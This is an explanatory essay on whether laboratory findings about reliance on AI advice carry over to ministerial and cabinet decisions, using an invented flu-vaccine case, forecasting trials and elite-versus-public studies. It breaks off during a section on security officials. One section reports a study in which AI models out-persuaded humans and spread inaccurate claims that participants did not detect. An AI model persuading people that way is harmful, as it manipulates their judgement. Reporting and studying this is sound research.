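# Whether laboratory findings on AI advice transfer to cabinet-level decisions

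## What the experiments measure and what a cabinet does

Experiments on AI advice study what people do when an AI system gives them a forecast, recommendation, summary or argument and leaves the decision to them. The participants are nearly always students, online workers, officials or managers. Hardly any are ministers or heads of government, so anyone predicting how a government would handle such advice has to extrapolate from other people's behaviour.

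A cabinet-level decision is a choice that a head of government, a minister or a cabinet makes or formally approves, usually on advice from officials. An experimental finding transfers when it holds for people, AI systems, outcomes and settings other than the ones the researchers tested. The target is the combination of leaders, decision and setting to which someone wants to apply the finding. Transfer depends on the target, so the same experiment might be a decent guide to how a transport minister reads a traffic forecast but a poor guide to how a prime minister reads an intelligence assessment just before a war.

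### The advice experiment

The usual design is psychology's judge-advisor system, in which one party advises and the other judges. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies of whether people rely on AI when they should, 20 of which used a version of this design with two or more steps. In a loan-approval task, which some of those studies used, a participant reads an application and records a first judgement on whether the borrower will repay. The screen then shows the AI system's recommendation, sometimes with an explanation, and the participant keeps or changes the first answer. The researcher, who knows whether the borrower repaid, scores the final answer, and the participant moves on to the next application.

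To identify causes, the researcher randomly assigns participants to different versions of the task. One group might see bare recommendations while another sees recommendations with reasons. Because the groups otherwise differ only by chance, a gap between their average scores that is too large to be luck must be the effect of what they saw.

Researchers collect the first judgement so they can see whether the participant and the system disagree. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that if both think the borrower will repay, nobody can tell whether the participant relied on the advice. Only disagreements can show this, and when one side is right and the other wrong, they can end in four ways.

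| First judgement | AI advice | What the participant does | Usual name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Keeps own answer | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Switches to the AI's answer | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Switches to the AI's answer | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps own answer | Incorrect self-reliance, a form of under-reliance |

The simplest measure is switching, the share of initial disagreements in which the participant adopts the AI's answer. Where the answer is a number, researchers can compute the weight of advice, which is the distance the participant moved divided by the distance between the first estimate and the advice. Someone who first guesses 100, reads advice of 200 and settles on 150 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. Researchers need a measure of accuracy, the share of final answers that are right, to tell whether moving was wise,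 because neither switching nor weight of advice shows this. Of the 22 studies in the review, 16 reported accuracy.

Automation bias is following wrong automated advice when one could have seen that it was wrong. The over-reliance row of the table is fairly good evidence of it, because the participant had the right answer before the advice arrived, though some of those answers may have been lucky guesses. Algorithm aversion is rejecting automated advice that is right, or that is more reliable than one's own judgement. The bottom row is only weak evidence of it, because people also discount advice from other people. To separate distrust of machines from a general reluctance to take advice, an experiment needs another group that receives the same advice under a human adviser's name.

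Calibration is how closely people's stated confidence matches how often they are right. If a well-calibrated person gives 50 answers with 80% confidence, about 40 will be right. An experiment can measure calibration if participants rate their confidence in each answer. Ratings from before and after the advice will show whether it made people more confident without making them more accurate. Eight of the 22 studies collected such ratings.

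The two-step design makes reliance measurable by having participants give their own answer before they see the AI's recommendation. According to *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), experts may pay less attention to a recommendation once they have spent time and effort on an answer of their own. A minister does not normally write down a view before opening the file, so participants in these experiments may rely on the advice less than a minister would.

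### One decision, from submission to approval

In an invented but ordinary case, a British-style parliamentary government is deciding whether to buy four million extra doses of flu vaccine before the winter. In May an analyst in the health department runs a forecasting model, which puts the chance of a severe season at 70%. The analyst drafts a paper with that figure and a paragraph on the model's past errors. The department's doctors, accountants and lawyers each amend the draft, and a senior official cuts it down to a submission, a two-page paper with three options and a recommendation. The forecast is now half a sentence saying that a severe season is likely, and the paragraph on errors is gone. The minister's private office, the small staff who control what reaches the minister's desk, holds the submission back until after a difficult week in parliament. A political adviser attaches a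 note about last year's headlines on wasted vaccine. The minister reads the submission and the note on a train, asks one question about cost and picks the middle option, two million doses.

The sum is more than the department may spend on its own, so the minister writes to colleagues. Officials in the finance ministry brief their own minister against the purchase, the two offices bargain, and a committee of ministers settles on 1.5 million doses. The cabinet approves the committee's conclusions without discussion. These arrangements vary considerably between governments, and a president with a strong personal staff may skip many of the steps.

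It is hard to say who in this case took the AI's advice. The analyst saw the model's output, the minister saw half a sentence derived from it, and the cabinet saw a figure for the number of doses. The minister may also have asked a chatbot directly, as some ministers now do.

Besides filtering by officials, four other differences from the loan task could change how people use the advice. Cabinet decisions put lives and public money at stake, while the online worker risks at most a small bonus. Ministers also have political incentives, because voters, party colleagues and cabinet rivals will judge the choice by how it looks, whatever its merits. Secrecy often prevents ministers from showing a file to an outside expert, and it prevents researchers from observing the discussions. Finally, unlike anonymous participants, ministers are personally accountable. They expect to have to justify the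 decision to people who can reward or punish them, in parliament or years later at an inquiry.

None of these differences has an obvious effect on how much a minister would rely on AI advice. High stakes might make a minister check the forecast more carefully, or might equally make the minister more reluctant to abandon it, because a leader who followed the model can cite it in their defence if the winter goes badly.

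### People, treatments, outcomes and settings

Researchers treat gaps like these as problems of external validity, which is whether a causal finding holds beyond the experiment that produced it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards for trials of AI assistance, follows the methodologists Shadish, Cook and Campbell in listing four reasons a finding may fail to carry over: differences in the people, the treatment, the outcome or the setting.

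A little notation shows what this asks for. Let P be the participants, T whether they receive the advice (1) or not (0), Y the outcome and c the setting. The experiment estimates

average over P of [ Y(T = 1, c) − Y(T = 0, c) ]

and the government wants to know

average over P\* of [ Y\*(T\* = 1, c\*) − Y\*(T\* = 0, c\*) ]

where an asterisk marks the version of each thing found in the target. The two averages may be equal even if everything with an asterisk is different. But somebody has to argue that they are, and the argument has four parts.

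The most familiar worry is that the participants differ from ministers. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 recruited lay people or online crowd workers, about 309 per study on average. Such a difference is a problem only if it changes the effect being measured. If older people switch less often than younger ones, for example, a researcher can give the older participants more weight until the sample resembles a cabinet in age. Weighting works only for traits that vary within the sample. Pools of online workers don't include even a few serving ministers who could be given more weight, so researchers cannot tell from the data whether holding office changes how a person uses advice.

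The treatment in these experiments is the AI's advice, and its effect depends on its form. *Beyond Recommender* (2024) compared an AI that recommended an answer with one that only supplied analysis and one that played devil's advocate. The devil's advocate reduced over-reliance and increased under-reliance, whether the AI's performance was high or low. The recommender did the opposite. The analyser reduced both, but only when the AI performed badly. The summary "people over-rely on AI" therefore omits under-reliance, which a ministry also needs to know about. Seven of the 22 reviewed studies used a simulated AI instead of a working one.

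Outcomes may be the hardest of the four to match. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have developed their measures mostly on classification tasks, where each case has a fixed right answer. The vaccine purchase has no such answer. A mild winter would not prove a 70% forecast wrong, and nobody can observe what would have happened if the government had bought all four million doses.

The setting is everything that was the same for all participants, such as the country, the year, the rules and the single session at a screen. Random assignment cannot show how the setting affected the results, because no participant experienced a different one. For example, most studies in the review measured reliance in one-off encounters, whereas a health minister deals with the same department, and perhaps the same model, for a year or more. The 2026 guidelines cautiously conclude that a single study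 is informative about one specific configuration and should not count as evidence about AI effects in general.

Julian Reiss, a philosopher at Durham University, thinks the whole vocabulary of internal and external validity encourages bad reasoning about evidence. He argues that it leads people to assume, wrongly, that they must establish a causal claim in an experimental model before making it about the target. The objection has some force for cabinets. Minutes, inquiry reports and memoirs are evidence about the target itself, and a reader could learn a good deal from them about how ministers treat forecasts without any experiment. But these records seldom isolate a cause. A minister who followed the forecast may have wanted to buy the vaccine anyway, and it takes something like random assignment to tell whether the forecast changed the decision.

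### Size, direction and mechanism

Suppose an experiment finds that AI advice raises the share of correct answers by 12 percentage points. Three things might transfer from this experiment to a cabinet, and the conditions required for each are very different.

The size of the effect, the 12 points, is the hardest result to transfer. It transfers only if the people, treatment, outcome and setting all match the target in every respect that matters, or if someone can correct for each mismatch. A finance ministry needs the size to judge whether an AI forecasting unit would repay its cost, but will rarely get it from a laboratory.

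It takes less evidence to conclude only that advice helps rather than harms. Researchers can test this by deliberately varying the conditions, with students and nurses, low and high pay, and several countries and AI systems. If the effect is positive in all of them, and the target setting plausibly falls within the range they span, the effect is probably positive there too. This inference depends mostly on the second condition. If no study includes anyone who could lose office over the answer, a cabinet may well fall outside the range, and more replications with students would not change that.

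One mechanism proposed in this literature to explain over-reliance is a trade-off over effort: people weigh the trouble of checking advice against what they would gain from a right answer, and they over-rely less when the right answer matters a lot to them. Ministers probably make the same trade-off, but it could produce either less over-reliance in the minister's office than in the laboratory, or more. The vaccine decision matters far more than a practice loan, which ought to make the minister check more. But the minister also has only ten minutes and no training in epidemiology, which makes checking harder.

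The claim that "the finding transfers" is therefore too loose to act on. An official deciding whether to restore the missing paragraph on the model's errors needs to know only the direction of the effect, and knowing the mechanism will help the official write it. But neither is enough to establish the finance ministry's 12-point figure.

### Mook's defence of artificial experiments

Some experimenters would say that complaints about students and toy tasks miss the purpose of the work. In a classic 1983 article in *American Psychologist*, the psychologist Douglas Mook argued that many experiments are meant to test theories, not to predict behaviour outside the laboratory. The experimenter creates the conditions under which a theory predicts a certain result, and the outcome counts for or against the theory. Even an artificial finding may be interesting because it shows that something can happen,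 however rarely it does. Mook added that artificiality sometimes strengthens a generalisation. If people with plenty of time, a simple task and no boss to please still abandon right answers for wrong advice, it is hard to blame the pressures of office.

Others have made the same distinction. *Beyond External Validity* (Calder, Phillips and Tybout, 1983) holds that external validity concerns the applicability of research and is relatively less important than other kinds of validity when the aim is to test a theory. *The Criteria of Sound Research*, a chapter in a W. W. Norton psychology textbook, uses Stanley Milgram's obedience study as its example. Few people are ever ordered by an authority to hurt a stranger, yet the study helps explain why such things have happened. The same chapter calls external validity critical when research is meant to bear directly on events in the outside world.

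A government that consults an experiment usually wants to predict what will happen. A health department, for example, may want to know whether ministers will buy too much vaccine once forecasts come from an AI system. Mook's defence does not apply to predictions drawn from the laboratory. An experiment showing that such overbuying can happen is still enough to justify a small precaution, such as stating the model's error rate in every submission. Banning the model or buying it for every ministry would require evidence of how often the effect occurs and how serious it is.

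### Following advice and deciding better

Many of the measures above record whether people follow advice, not whether they make good decisions. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows that people can follow advice at the same rate and make very different numbers of correct decisions. In a version of its example with 30 yes-or-no cases, the AI is right in 20, and the participant follows it in 20, or two-thirds of the time. If those are the same 20 cases, the participant overrules the AI in the ten cases where it is wrong and scores 30 out of 30. If the participant instead follows all ten pieces of bad advice and only ten of the good ones, the score is 10 out of 30.

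*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs* cites a run of studies in which a person working with an AI was usually less accurate than the AI alone, although early researchers had expected the pair to beat either one. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) offers a way to find out why. It compares a participant's payoff with what a perfectly rational decision-maker would expect in the same task, and divides the shortfall into two parts. One part comes from following the AI too often or too seldom overall, and the other from failing to tell when it deserves trust. These problems need different remedies, because a warning may change how often a minister follows a model but will not help the minister see which forecast is bad.

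The 2026 guidelines warn that AI help may raise scores by making answers more fluent or simply longer, without improving the ability the scores are supposed to measure. People who grade policy memos will be familiar with this problem.

So an experiment may support the claim that leaders will follow the advice without supporting the claim that their decisions will be better. The second claim needs evidence that the system is right about the kinds of questions the cabinet faces, and that someone between the analyst and the cabinet table can spot when it is wrong. It also needs an agreed standard of "better", which for a vaccine order is itself a political matter. A cabinet that followed the flu forecast every year would do exactly as well as the forecast, and experiments on loan applications cannot measure how good that forecast is.

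## Choosing the finding and checking which AI system was tested

Suppose the health department is considering an AI assistant for its flu analysts, and a consultant says that "AI improves judgement". Nobody can check whether that claim transfers, because it leaves out whose judgement improved, with which system, compared with what, on which outcome and over what period.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* includes a template for supplying the missing parts. It has places for the people and their task, the access to AI they received, the size of the change with its margin of error, the outcome that changed, the alternative used for comparison, and the length of the study. It ends with the limits beyond which more evidence would be needed. A finding that doesn't fit the template has usually been stated more strongly than the experiment supports. Nobody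 has yet validated the guidelines as a whole, but filling in the template takes very little effort.

### One trial, written out in full

Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, tested forecasting, which is closer to government work than loan applications are. On 21 November 2023 they asked participants on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, to forecast six numbers about five weeks ahead. These included how many refugees and migrants would reach Europe by sea in December, and Bitcoin's hash rate, the computing power its network uses. Participants earned $5 and had a chance of a $100 prize for accuracy.

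The researchers randomly divided participants into three groups and required everyone to use a chat window at least once. Two groups talked to GPT-4-Turbo, which OpenAI had released two weeks earlier. One group's model had a prompt (standing instructions) based on the habits of superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The prompt told the model to start from how often similar events had happened and then adjust. The other group's prompt told the model to neglect these base rates and be overconfident. The control group talked to a much weaker model, DaVinci-003, with instructions to give no forecasts.

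To make the six questions comparable, the researchers divided each error by the standard deviation of the control group's errors on that question. The average error was 0.89 in the control group, 0.68 with the helpful assistant (24% lower) and 0.64 with the biased one (28% lower). The difference between the two assistants could easily be due to chance.

| Part of the claim | The forecasting trial (helpful assistant) | The flu vaccine case |
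|---|---|---|
| People | 991 online participants | Analysts, officials and ministers |
| Task | Forecast six numbers | Forecast one season, then choose how much to buy |
| AI access | GPT-4-Turbo by chat, with a forecasting prompt and no internet | A forecasting model run by one analyst |
| Comparison | A weak chatbot that gave no forecasts | The department's forecast without the AI |
| Outcome | Average error | Quality of the purchase |
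| Change | 0.21 lower (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.28) | Unknown |
| Period | One session, with answers five weeks later | May to the end of winter |

The comparison row may be the biggest surprise, since no group worked without AI. Schoenegger and colleagues gave all three groups AI so that the groups would put in similar effort. They concede that their data cannot rule out that people did worse with the assistants than they would have without AI, though they think this unlikely. A health department already has epidemiologists, so a comparison with a deliberately unhelpful chatbot is little help in judging what an assistant would add.

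The 24% in the people row describes only people who used the assistant. The researchers recruited 1,152 participants and, under a rule announced in advance, dropped 161 who failed an attention check or never used the chat. The guidelines treat the effect of being offered a tool as the main result. For a ministry, that effect would probably be smaller, because it can offer a minister an assistant but cannot make the minister open it.

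The biased assistant's unexpected success came largely from the Bitcoin question. Many participants guessed far too low, perhaps because they confused the hash rate with the price, so the biased assistant's inflated numbers brought its users closer to the correct answer. Without that question, error fell by 41% with the helpful assistant and 29% with the biased one. The researchers ran this analysis after seeing the data, so it deserves less weight. Still, on the refugee question, the closest to a ministry's work, the helpful assistant's users had about half the control group's error (0.34 against 0.71), while the biased assistant's users barely improved on it (0.68). A department that read only the averages might conclude that the prompt does not matter.

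Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that discussing numbers with a capable model makes people think harder, which would explain why even bad advice helped. If so, the benefit goes to the person having the conversation. The flu analyst might benefit, but the minister who reads only half a sentence would not.

### Better than people, worse than the AI

The result of a single trial can be a fluke. The guidelines cite evidence that when other researchers repeat studies in the social and behavioural sciences, the effects are typically less than half the original size. A meta-analysis, which pools many experiments, offers some protection against flukes but usually gives a vaguer claim.

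Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured effects using Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). The claim that AI improves judgement is therefore true only when the comparison is with people alone. That comparison matters to a government that will keep a person in charge regardless, while the comparison with the better of the two matters to a government deciding whether to let officials overrule the model.

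Results differed by type of task, and the difference was statistically significant. In choices between fixed options, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.27). In open-ended creation, such as producing a text or an image, the combination did slightly better (g = 0.19), but with only 34 results this gain could be due to chance. In the vaccine case, the analyst who drafts the paper is doing a creation task and the minister who picks an option is doing a decision task, so a department shouldn't apply a result from one to the other.

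Relative skill made an even larger difference. Human-AI combinations beat both parties when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46) and fell short of the AI when it was better (g = −0.54). One of the pooled experiments shows this using the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. At classifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time, and the two together 90%. The likely reason, which the researchers offer as a hypothesis, is that people who are good at a task also know when to distrust the advice. On most subjects a minister is like the people judging hotel reviews, while the department's specialists may be like those classifying birds.

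Most of those experiments predate the current kind of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI only, with 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all of them new. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) and again did worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). The second figure looks worse than the 2024 one, but the margins of error overlap and the experiments differ, so it is weak evidence that newer models have made the combination worse.

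Some details changed. Explanations made no detectable difference in the 2024 analysis, but in the newer experiments people gained more from AI when it explained itself. Crowdworkers gained less than other participants, so online samples might understate the benefit to professionals. AI outperformed people mostly in decision tasks, and the two performed about equally on creation tasks. These are correlations across very different experiments, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat them as hypotheses. They used AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers, with only small checks by hand. Because they accepted only peer-reviewed papers, even an October 2026 update must rest largely on models that have since been replaced.

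### What persuasion shows about advice

People can easily mistake persuasion experiments for evidence about advice. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four persuasion experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with models up to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Online participants chatted by text with an AI system or a human persuader, without being told which. In three of the experiments, the persuader tried to shift their views towards a set position on a British policy question. The AI shifted views more than every group of humans did, and it beat elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points on a 100-point scale. In the fourth, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

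A persuader succeeds by changing someone's mind, whether or not the position argued for is right, but an adviser may succeed by leaving a correct view alone. In terms of the reliance measures in the previous section, a persuasion experiment counts how often people change their minds without recording who was right to begin with, so it cannot show that ministers would decide better with AI advice or rely on it too much.

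The study does provide evidence that people mostly can't tell sound claims from false ones while talking to an AI, which anyone taking its advice has to do. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether participants thought the persuader had made things up (a correlation of 0.05), and the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. This is a warning for a minister who questions a chatbot alone, but it applies less to a submission that a department's specialists have checked. The AI's advantage was also somewhat smaller among participants who already knew more about the issue (5.4 points compared with 7.0).

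When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, an initial 12.9-point shift in attitudes had shrunk to 1.9 points. That is reassuring about public opinion, but a minister may sign an order on the day of the conversation, before the effect has faded.

### A result belongs to a configuration

An experiment tests a particular model version with a particular prompt and interface, used by people with a certain amount of practice. Changing any of these can change the result. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write replies of about 50 words and wait about 90 seconds before sending them, as the debaters did, its 4.1-point advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching fell to zero. The advantage depended on long, instant replies, which a reader could not have learned from a headline about "frontier AI".

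The 2026 guidelines ask researchers to fix the model version for the whole study, since a provider may update it halfway through. They also ask researchers to publish the prompts, give the control group an identical screen without the AI features, and measure participants' experience with AI before assigning them to groups. A ministry can use the same list to compare the tested system with its own. Schoenegger and colleagues report nearly all the details needed for this comparison, including the 25-message limit. Their assistant had no internet access and was trained on data ending in April 2023. A department whose assistant can look up this week's hospital admissions is using a different system from the one tested, even if it copies the prompt word for word.

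The configuration can also change after a ministry has bought the system. If the supplier replaces the model in October, the ministry is no longer using the product it tested in June.

About a third of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used a simulated AI. A simulated adviser never goes out of date, and researchers can plant a chosen error to see who catches it, which is useful for studying mechanisms. But the researchers also choose how often the adviser errs and how obvious its errors are, so these studies cannot show how much over-reliance a real system would cause.

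### How a better model changes the result

Newer models are usually more accurate, and this can undermine an old finding in two ways. For yes-or-no questions the arithmetic is simple. Let a be the share of cases in which the AI is right, k the share of right advice that a person keeps, and c the share of wrong advice that the person catches. The share of right final answers is

a × k + (1 − a) × c

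and the person improves on the AI only if (1 − a) × c is greater than a × (1 − k), meaning that the errors they catch outnumber the right answers they throw away. The table applies this to 1,000 cases with invented figures.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right | 700 | 950 |
| Right advice kept (90%) | 630 | 855 |
| Wrong advice caught | 180 of 300 | 10 of 50 |
| Right final answers | 810 | 865 |
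| Wrong advice followed | 120 | 40 |

With the older model, the person adds 110 right answers to the AI's 700. With the newer model, the person does better than before but gets 85 fewer right answers than the AI alone. Deferring to the AI would now give better results, even if the person caught all 50 of its errors, because they would also reject 95 of its right answers. A finding that officials improve on the model could therefore be true in 2023 but false by 2026, even though officials are just as willing to accept good advice. Schoenegger and colleagues expect something like this for their own result. They compare it to chess, where a human partner could still make the difference from 1994 to 2004, before machines became much stronger.

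The table also assumes that the catch rate falls from 60% to 20%. A weak model makes some errors that anyone would notice, such as a flu season with more patients than the country has people. As models improve, these errors probably disappear first, leaving ones that are harder to notice, such as a well-argued forecast of 70% that depends on a misread vaccination table. A reader who has checked forty sound forecasts also has less reason to check the next one. The evidence that the catch rate falls is thinner than the evidence for the first effect. Hackenburg's participants missed false claims from capable models, but the experiments did not test whether weaker models' false claims were easier to spot.

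Fewer errors get through, 40 instead of 120, so the newer model is still better unless those 40 do more damage than the 120 did. An experiment could easily miss the problem. Raees and Papangelis point out that people can score well with a highly accurate system by complying with everything it recommends, which doesn't show that they can judge the advice.

A government can easily update one part of an old finding, a, by giving the new system forecasting questions and waiting for the outcomes. The questions should be new, because the outcomes of old ones may be in the system's training data. Estimating k and c requires people, and a department that has not measured them for the new system should not assume that the old values hold.

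### Signs that a finding is too old or too vague

A finding is too vague to apply to cabinet decisions if the paper identifies the system only as "ChatGPT" or "an AI tool", without a version, a prompt or the date of the experiment. The same is true if it is unclear what the comparison group had, or if the only outcome measured is how much participants trusted or liked the system.

Studies often don't report how the AI scored on its own, which is a more serious gap. In *AutoAnalysis*, fewer than one in ten results came with that score. Without it, a reader can learn that people did better with help, but not whether they should have overruled the AI less often or what a better model would change.

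A study's age alone is a poor guide to whether its findings still apply. A three-year-old experiment on whether people catch a planted error may still be useful, while a one-year-old estimate of how much a chatbot improves forecasts may already be obsolete. The clearest sign that a study is obsolete is that people did better than the AI in the experiment but do worse than the AI the ministry would use. A study may also be obsolete if the tested system failed because it lacked something the new one has, such as current data, or if the control group could now get the same help free on their phones. In any of these cases, the ministry can still use the study as a source of hypotheses, but it should not put the old percentage in a submission.

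## Comparing students, officials and politicians as experimental subjects

Even if an experiment tested the exact system that the health department plans to buy, its participants were probably not ministers. Political scientists have argued for years about how much that matters. Their evidence comes almost entirely from experiments without AI, but those experiments directly compare people who hold office with people who don't, which research on AI advice rarely does.

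The comparison requires a paired experiment, which is run in the same form on an elite sample and on ordinary citizens. An elite sample consists of people who hold or have held political, official, military or executive posts, regardless of talent.

### Why leaders might judge differently

Hafner-Burton, Hughes and Victor (2013), in *The Cognitive Revolution and the Political Psychology of Elite Decision Making*, argue that elites differ from the students who take part in most experiments. Part of the difference would come from selection, since someone who has fought elections for twenty years and still wants to be health minister may have had an unusual appetite for risk before taking office. Experience may change people further, since a minister has made many decisions and lived with the results. Expertise also gives a senior official facts and rules of thumb that a student lacks, so the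 official might see at once that a forecast is implausible.

Scholars disagree about whether leaders judge better or worse than other people. Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, point out that much of political science assumes politicians are more strategic than voters, while other work suggests that the personalities of office-seekers and the environment of office make some errors worse. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, describes a similar split over national security officials. Some scholars expect them to be rational, others overconfident, and others too cautious because their profession discourages analytic risks. Someone who knows only that ministers differ from the usual experimental subjects therefore can't tell whether to raise or lower a laboratory estimate.

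*Can We Generalize from Student Experiments to the Real World...?* (Mintz, Redd and Vedlitz, 2006) is often cited as a warning about using students as subjects. It reports that students and military officers made very different decisions in the same experiment, which is a good reason not to substitute undergraduates for officers. But officers are also older than students, better paid and more often male, so the comparison alone cannot show that military experience caused the difference.

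### Kertzer's case that the gap is overstated

Joshua Kertzer, a political scientist at Harvard, thinks researchers have exaggerated the gap between elites and the public. For *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), he gathered 26 studies that had each run the same randomised experiment on elites and on a public or convenience sample. Together the studies contained 162 treatments, such as a newspaper opinion piece that some participants read and others did not.

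Kertzer compared each treatment's effect on elites with its effect on the public. The two groups can respond alike even when they disagree. Suppose a warning about waste cuts support for the vaccine purchase from 80% to 70% among officials and from 50% to 40% among citizens. Officials still support the purchase more, but the warning lowers support by 10 percentage points in both groups. Someone applying an experiment to a cabinet needs to know this effect rather than the level of support.

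The difference between the effects on elites and citizens was statistically significant for 39 of the 162 treatments (24%). However, about eight false alarms would be expected from 162 tests at the usual 5% threshold, even if elites and citizens responded identically. Kertzer therefore applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which sets a stricter threshold to limit the share of false alarms among the positive results. Only 19 differences (11.7%) remained significant.

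He also compared attitudes, using surveys of 5,741 American foreign-policy elites and 20,479 members of the public between 1975 and 2018. The correlation between elite and public attitudes ranged from 0.38 to 0.80, depending on the year, and from 0.76 to 0.90 after he adjusted for demographic characteristics. Much of the apparent gap in opinion therefore reflected who holds elite posts rather than the effect of holding them. If the same is true of responses to experimental treatments, researchers could remove part of the gap by weighting a public sample to resemble elites.

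### What the replication changed

Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, rechecked Kertzer's analysis under a preregistered plan. They removed 23 treatments that they judged to be placebos, non-political or checks on the experiment, and merged similar treatments from the same study, which left 90 estimates. Most gaps were still not significant, as Kertzer had found, but the share that were significant after correction roughly doubled.

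Their more serious objection is that most of the treatments had no detectable effect on anyone. Only 28 significantly affected the public, and only 30 did so for elites. If an opinion piece changes neither officials' minds nor students', that is no evidence that the two groups would respond alike to one that worked. Some participants may not have read the material. Researchers can test for this with a manipulation check, a question that shows whether participants took in the treatment, but they reported one for only 13 of the 139 treatments that Guntermann and Lenz kept.

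| Treatments included | Number | Significant gap | Significant after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of Kertzer's | 162 | 24% | 12% |
| After removals and merging | 90 | 36% | 23% |
| Same, without well-known psychological biases | 66 | 41% | 30% |
| Same, with more than 50 elite participants | 69 | 39% | 26% |
| Same, with a significant effect on the public | 28 | 46% | 43% |
| Same, with a significant effect on elites | 30 | 63% | 63% |

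The last two rows probably overstate how common the gap is among treatments that worked. In a small sample, only a large estimate can reach significance, so selecting treatments with a significant effect on elites favors cases where chance exaggerated that effect and therefore the gap. Guntermann and Lenz think 28 and 30 treatments are too few for firm conclusions. It seems fair to say that Kertzer found no general gulf between elites and citizens, and that nobody yet knows how often the two groups respond differently to a treatment that works.

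The row on psychological biases is more encouraging for laboratory research. By subtraction, 24 of the 90 estimates tested established psychological biases, and before correction only 5 of those 24 showed a significant gap, compared with 27 of the other 66. Automation bias is more like these general habits of judgement than like an opinion about foreign policy, so it may be one of the findings more likely to transfer. With only 24 estimates from a handful of studies, the evidence is too thin to support a much stronger conclusion.

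Some of the exceptions were large and concerned important subjects. Guntermann and Lenz single out an experiment by Steven Rosenzweig in which ordinary citizens expected voters to reject candidates who supported political violence, while elites, if anything, thought such support might help. In a paired experiment reported in *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy*, Kertzer, Busby and colleagues (2026) also found that elites underestimated how strongly the public responds to cues from international organisations. In both cases the groups differed in their beliefs about the public, but not necessarily in how they reasoned. If an experiment's effect on online workers depends on a belief that ministers don't share, it is a poor guide to how ministers would respond.

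### Why "no significant difference" is weaker than "no difference"

Even when a treatment works on citizens, an elite sample may be too small to show that elites respond differently. Suppose a new briefing format raises support for a policy from 50% to 60% among citizens but has no effect on officials. Researchers test it on 1,000 citizens and 100 officials, showing the new format to half of each group.

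The true gap is 10 percentage points. With only 50 officials on each side of the comparison, the estimated effect on officials has a standard error of 10 points, so it will often be wrong by that much through chance alone. The estimated gap would have to exceed about 20 points to count as significant, so the researchers would detect the true gap only about 16% of the time. The other 84% of the time, they would report no significant difference between officials and citizens, even though the format worked on the citizens and had no effect on the officials.

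Statisticians call this detection rate the experiment's power. Guntermann and Lenz cite an estimate that average power in political science is 11%, so the invented example is not unusually bad. Even with 10,000 citizens, the researchers would need about 850 officials to reach the customary target of 80%, far more than any cabinet has.

The margin of error for the gap between two groups is more useful than whether the gap is statistically significant. If the 95% confidence interval runs from −2 to 3 points, the groups respond alike for most practical purposes. If it runs from −10 to 30, we learn almost nothing from the experiment, and it would be a mistake to take it as proof that the groups are similar.

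Low power doesn't explain all of Kertzer's result. Several of his studies estimated gaps near zero very precisely. When Guntermann and Lenz kept only elite samples of more than 50 people, the share of significant gaps hardly changed, although a sample of 51 is still smaller than the one in the example.

### Politicians and common errors of choice

Sheffer and colleagues gave decision tasks to sitting politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel and compared them with citizens who were not politicians. One task tested whether participants were influenced by sunk costs, which cannot be recovered and which a rational decision-maker would therefore ignore. Participants voted on whether to extend a small loan programme, and the politicians were more inclined than the citizens to continue it because of what had already been spent on it.

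The politicians also stuck more closely to a policy when the researchers presented it as the status quo. Their decisions about risk depended strongly on framing, which is how someone describes otherwise identical options. For example, describing a vaccine as protecting 90% of people may lead to different choices than describing it as failing 10% of them. Finally, politicians differed from citizens in how they weighed the present against the future.

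These results are evidence against the assumption that selection and experience remove ordinary errors. They also show that citizen samples can be useful but misleading, since a researcher who had tested only citizens on sunk costs would have found the right direction of the effect but underestimated its size among politicians. We cannot tell from these tasks why politicians were more prone to the error. They may be more stubborn, or they may have learned at work that reversing a decision has bad consequences.

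Bram, a political scientist at the University of Texas, Dallas, found a closer match in people's willingness to entrench their own party's power. Across five experiments, local politicians, state legislators and members of the public were about equally willing to do so, though the tendency was stronger among politicians running in highly competitive districts. Politicians may thus resemble the public on average but differ considerably from one another, so the average could mislead someone trying to predict how a particular minister will behave.

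### How well security officials judge their own certainty

Most elite samples are small, but Friedman surveyed 1,894 officials between 2015 and 2023 at four institutions: the US National War College, the NATO Defense College, and military schools in Canada and Norway. About three-quarters were serving military personnel, and such colleges normally teach officers who have reached the rank of colonel. The civilians came from foreign ministries, intelligence agencies and other parts of government.

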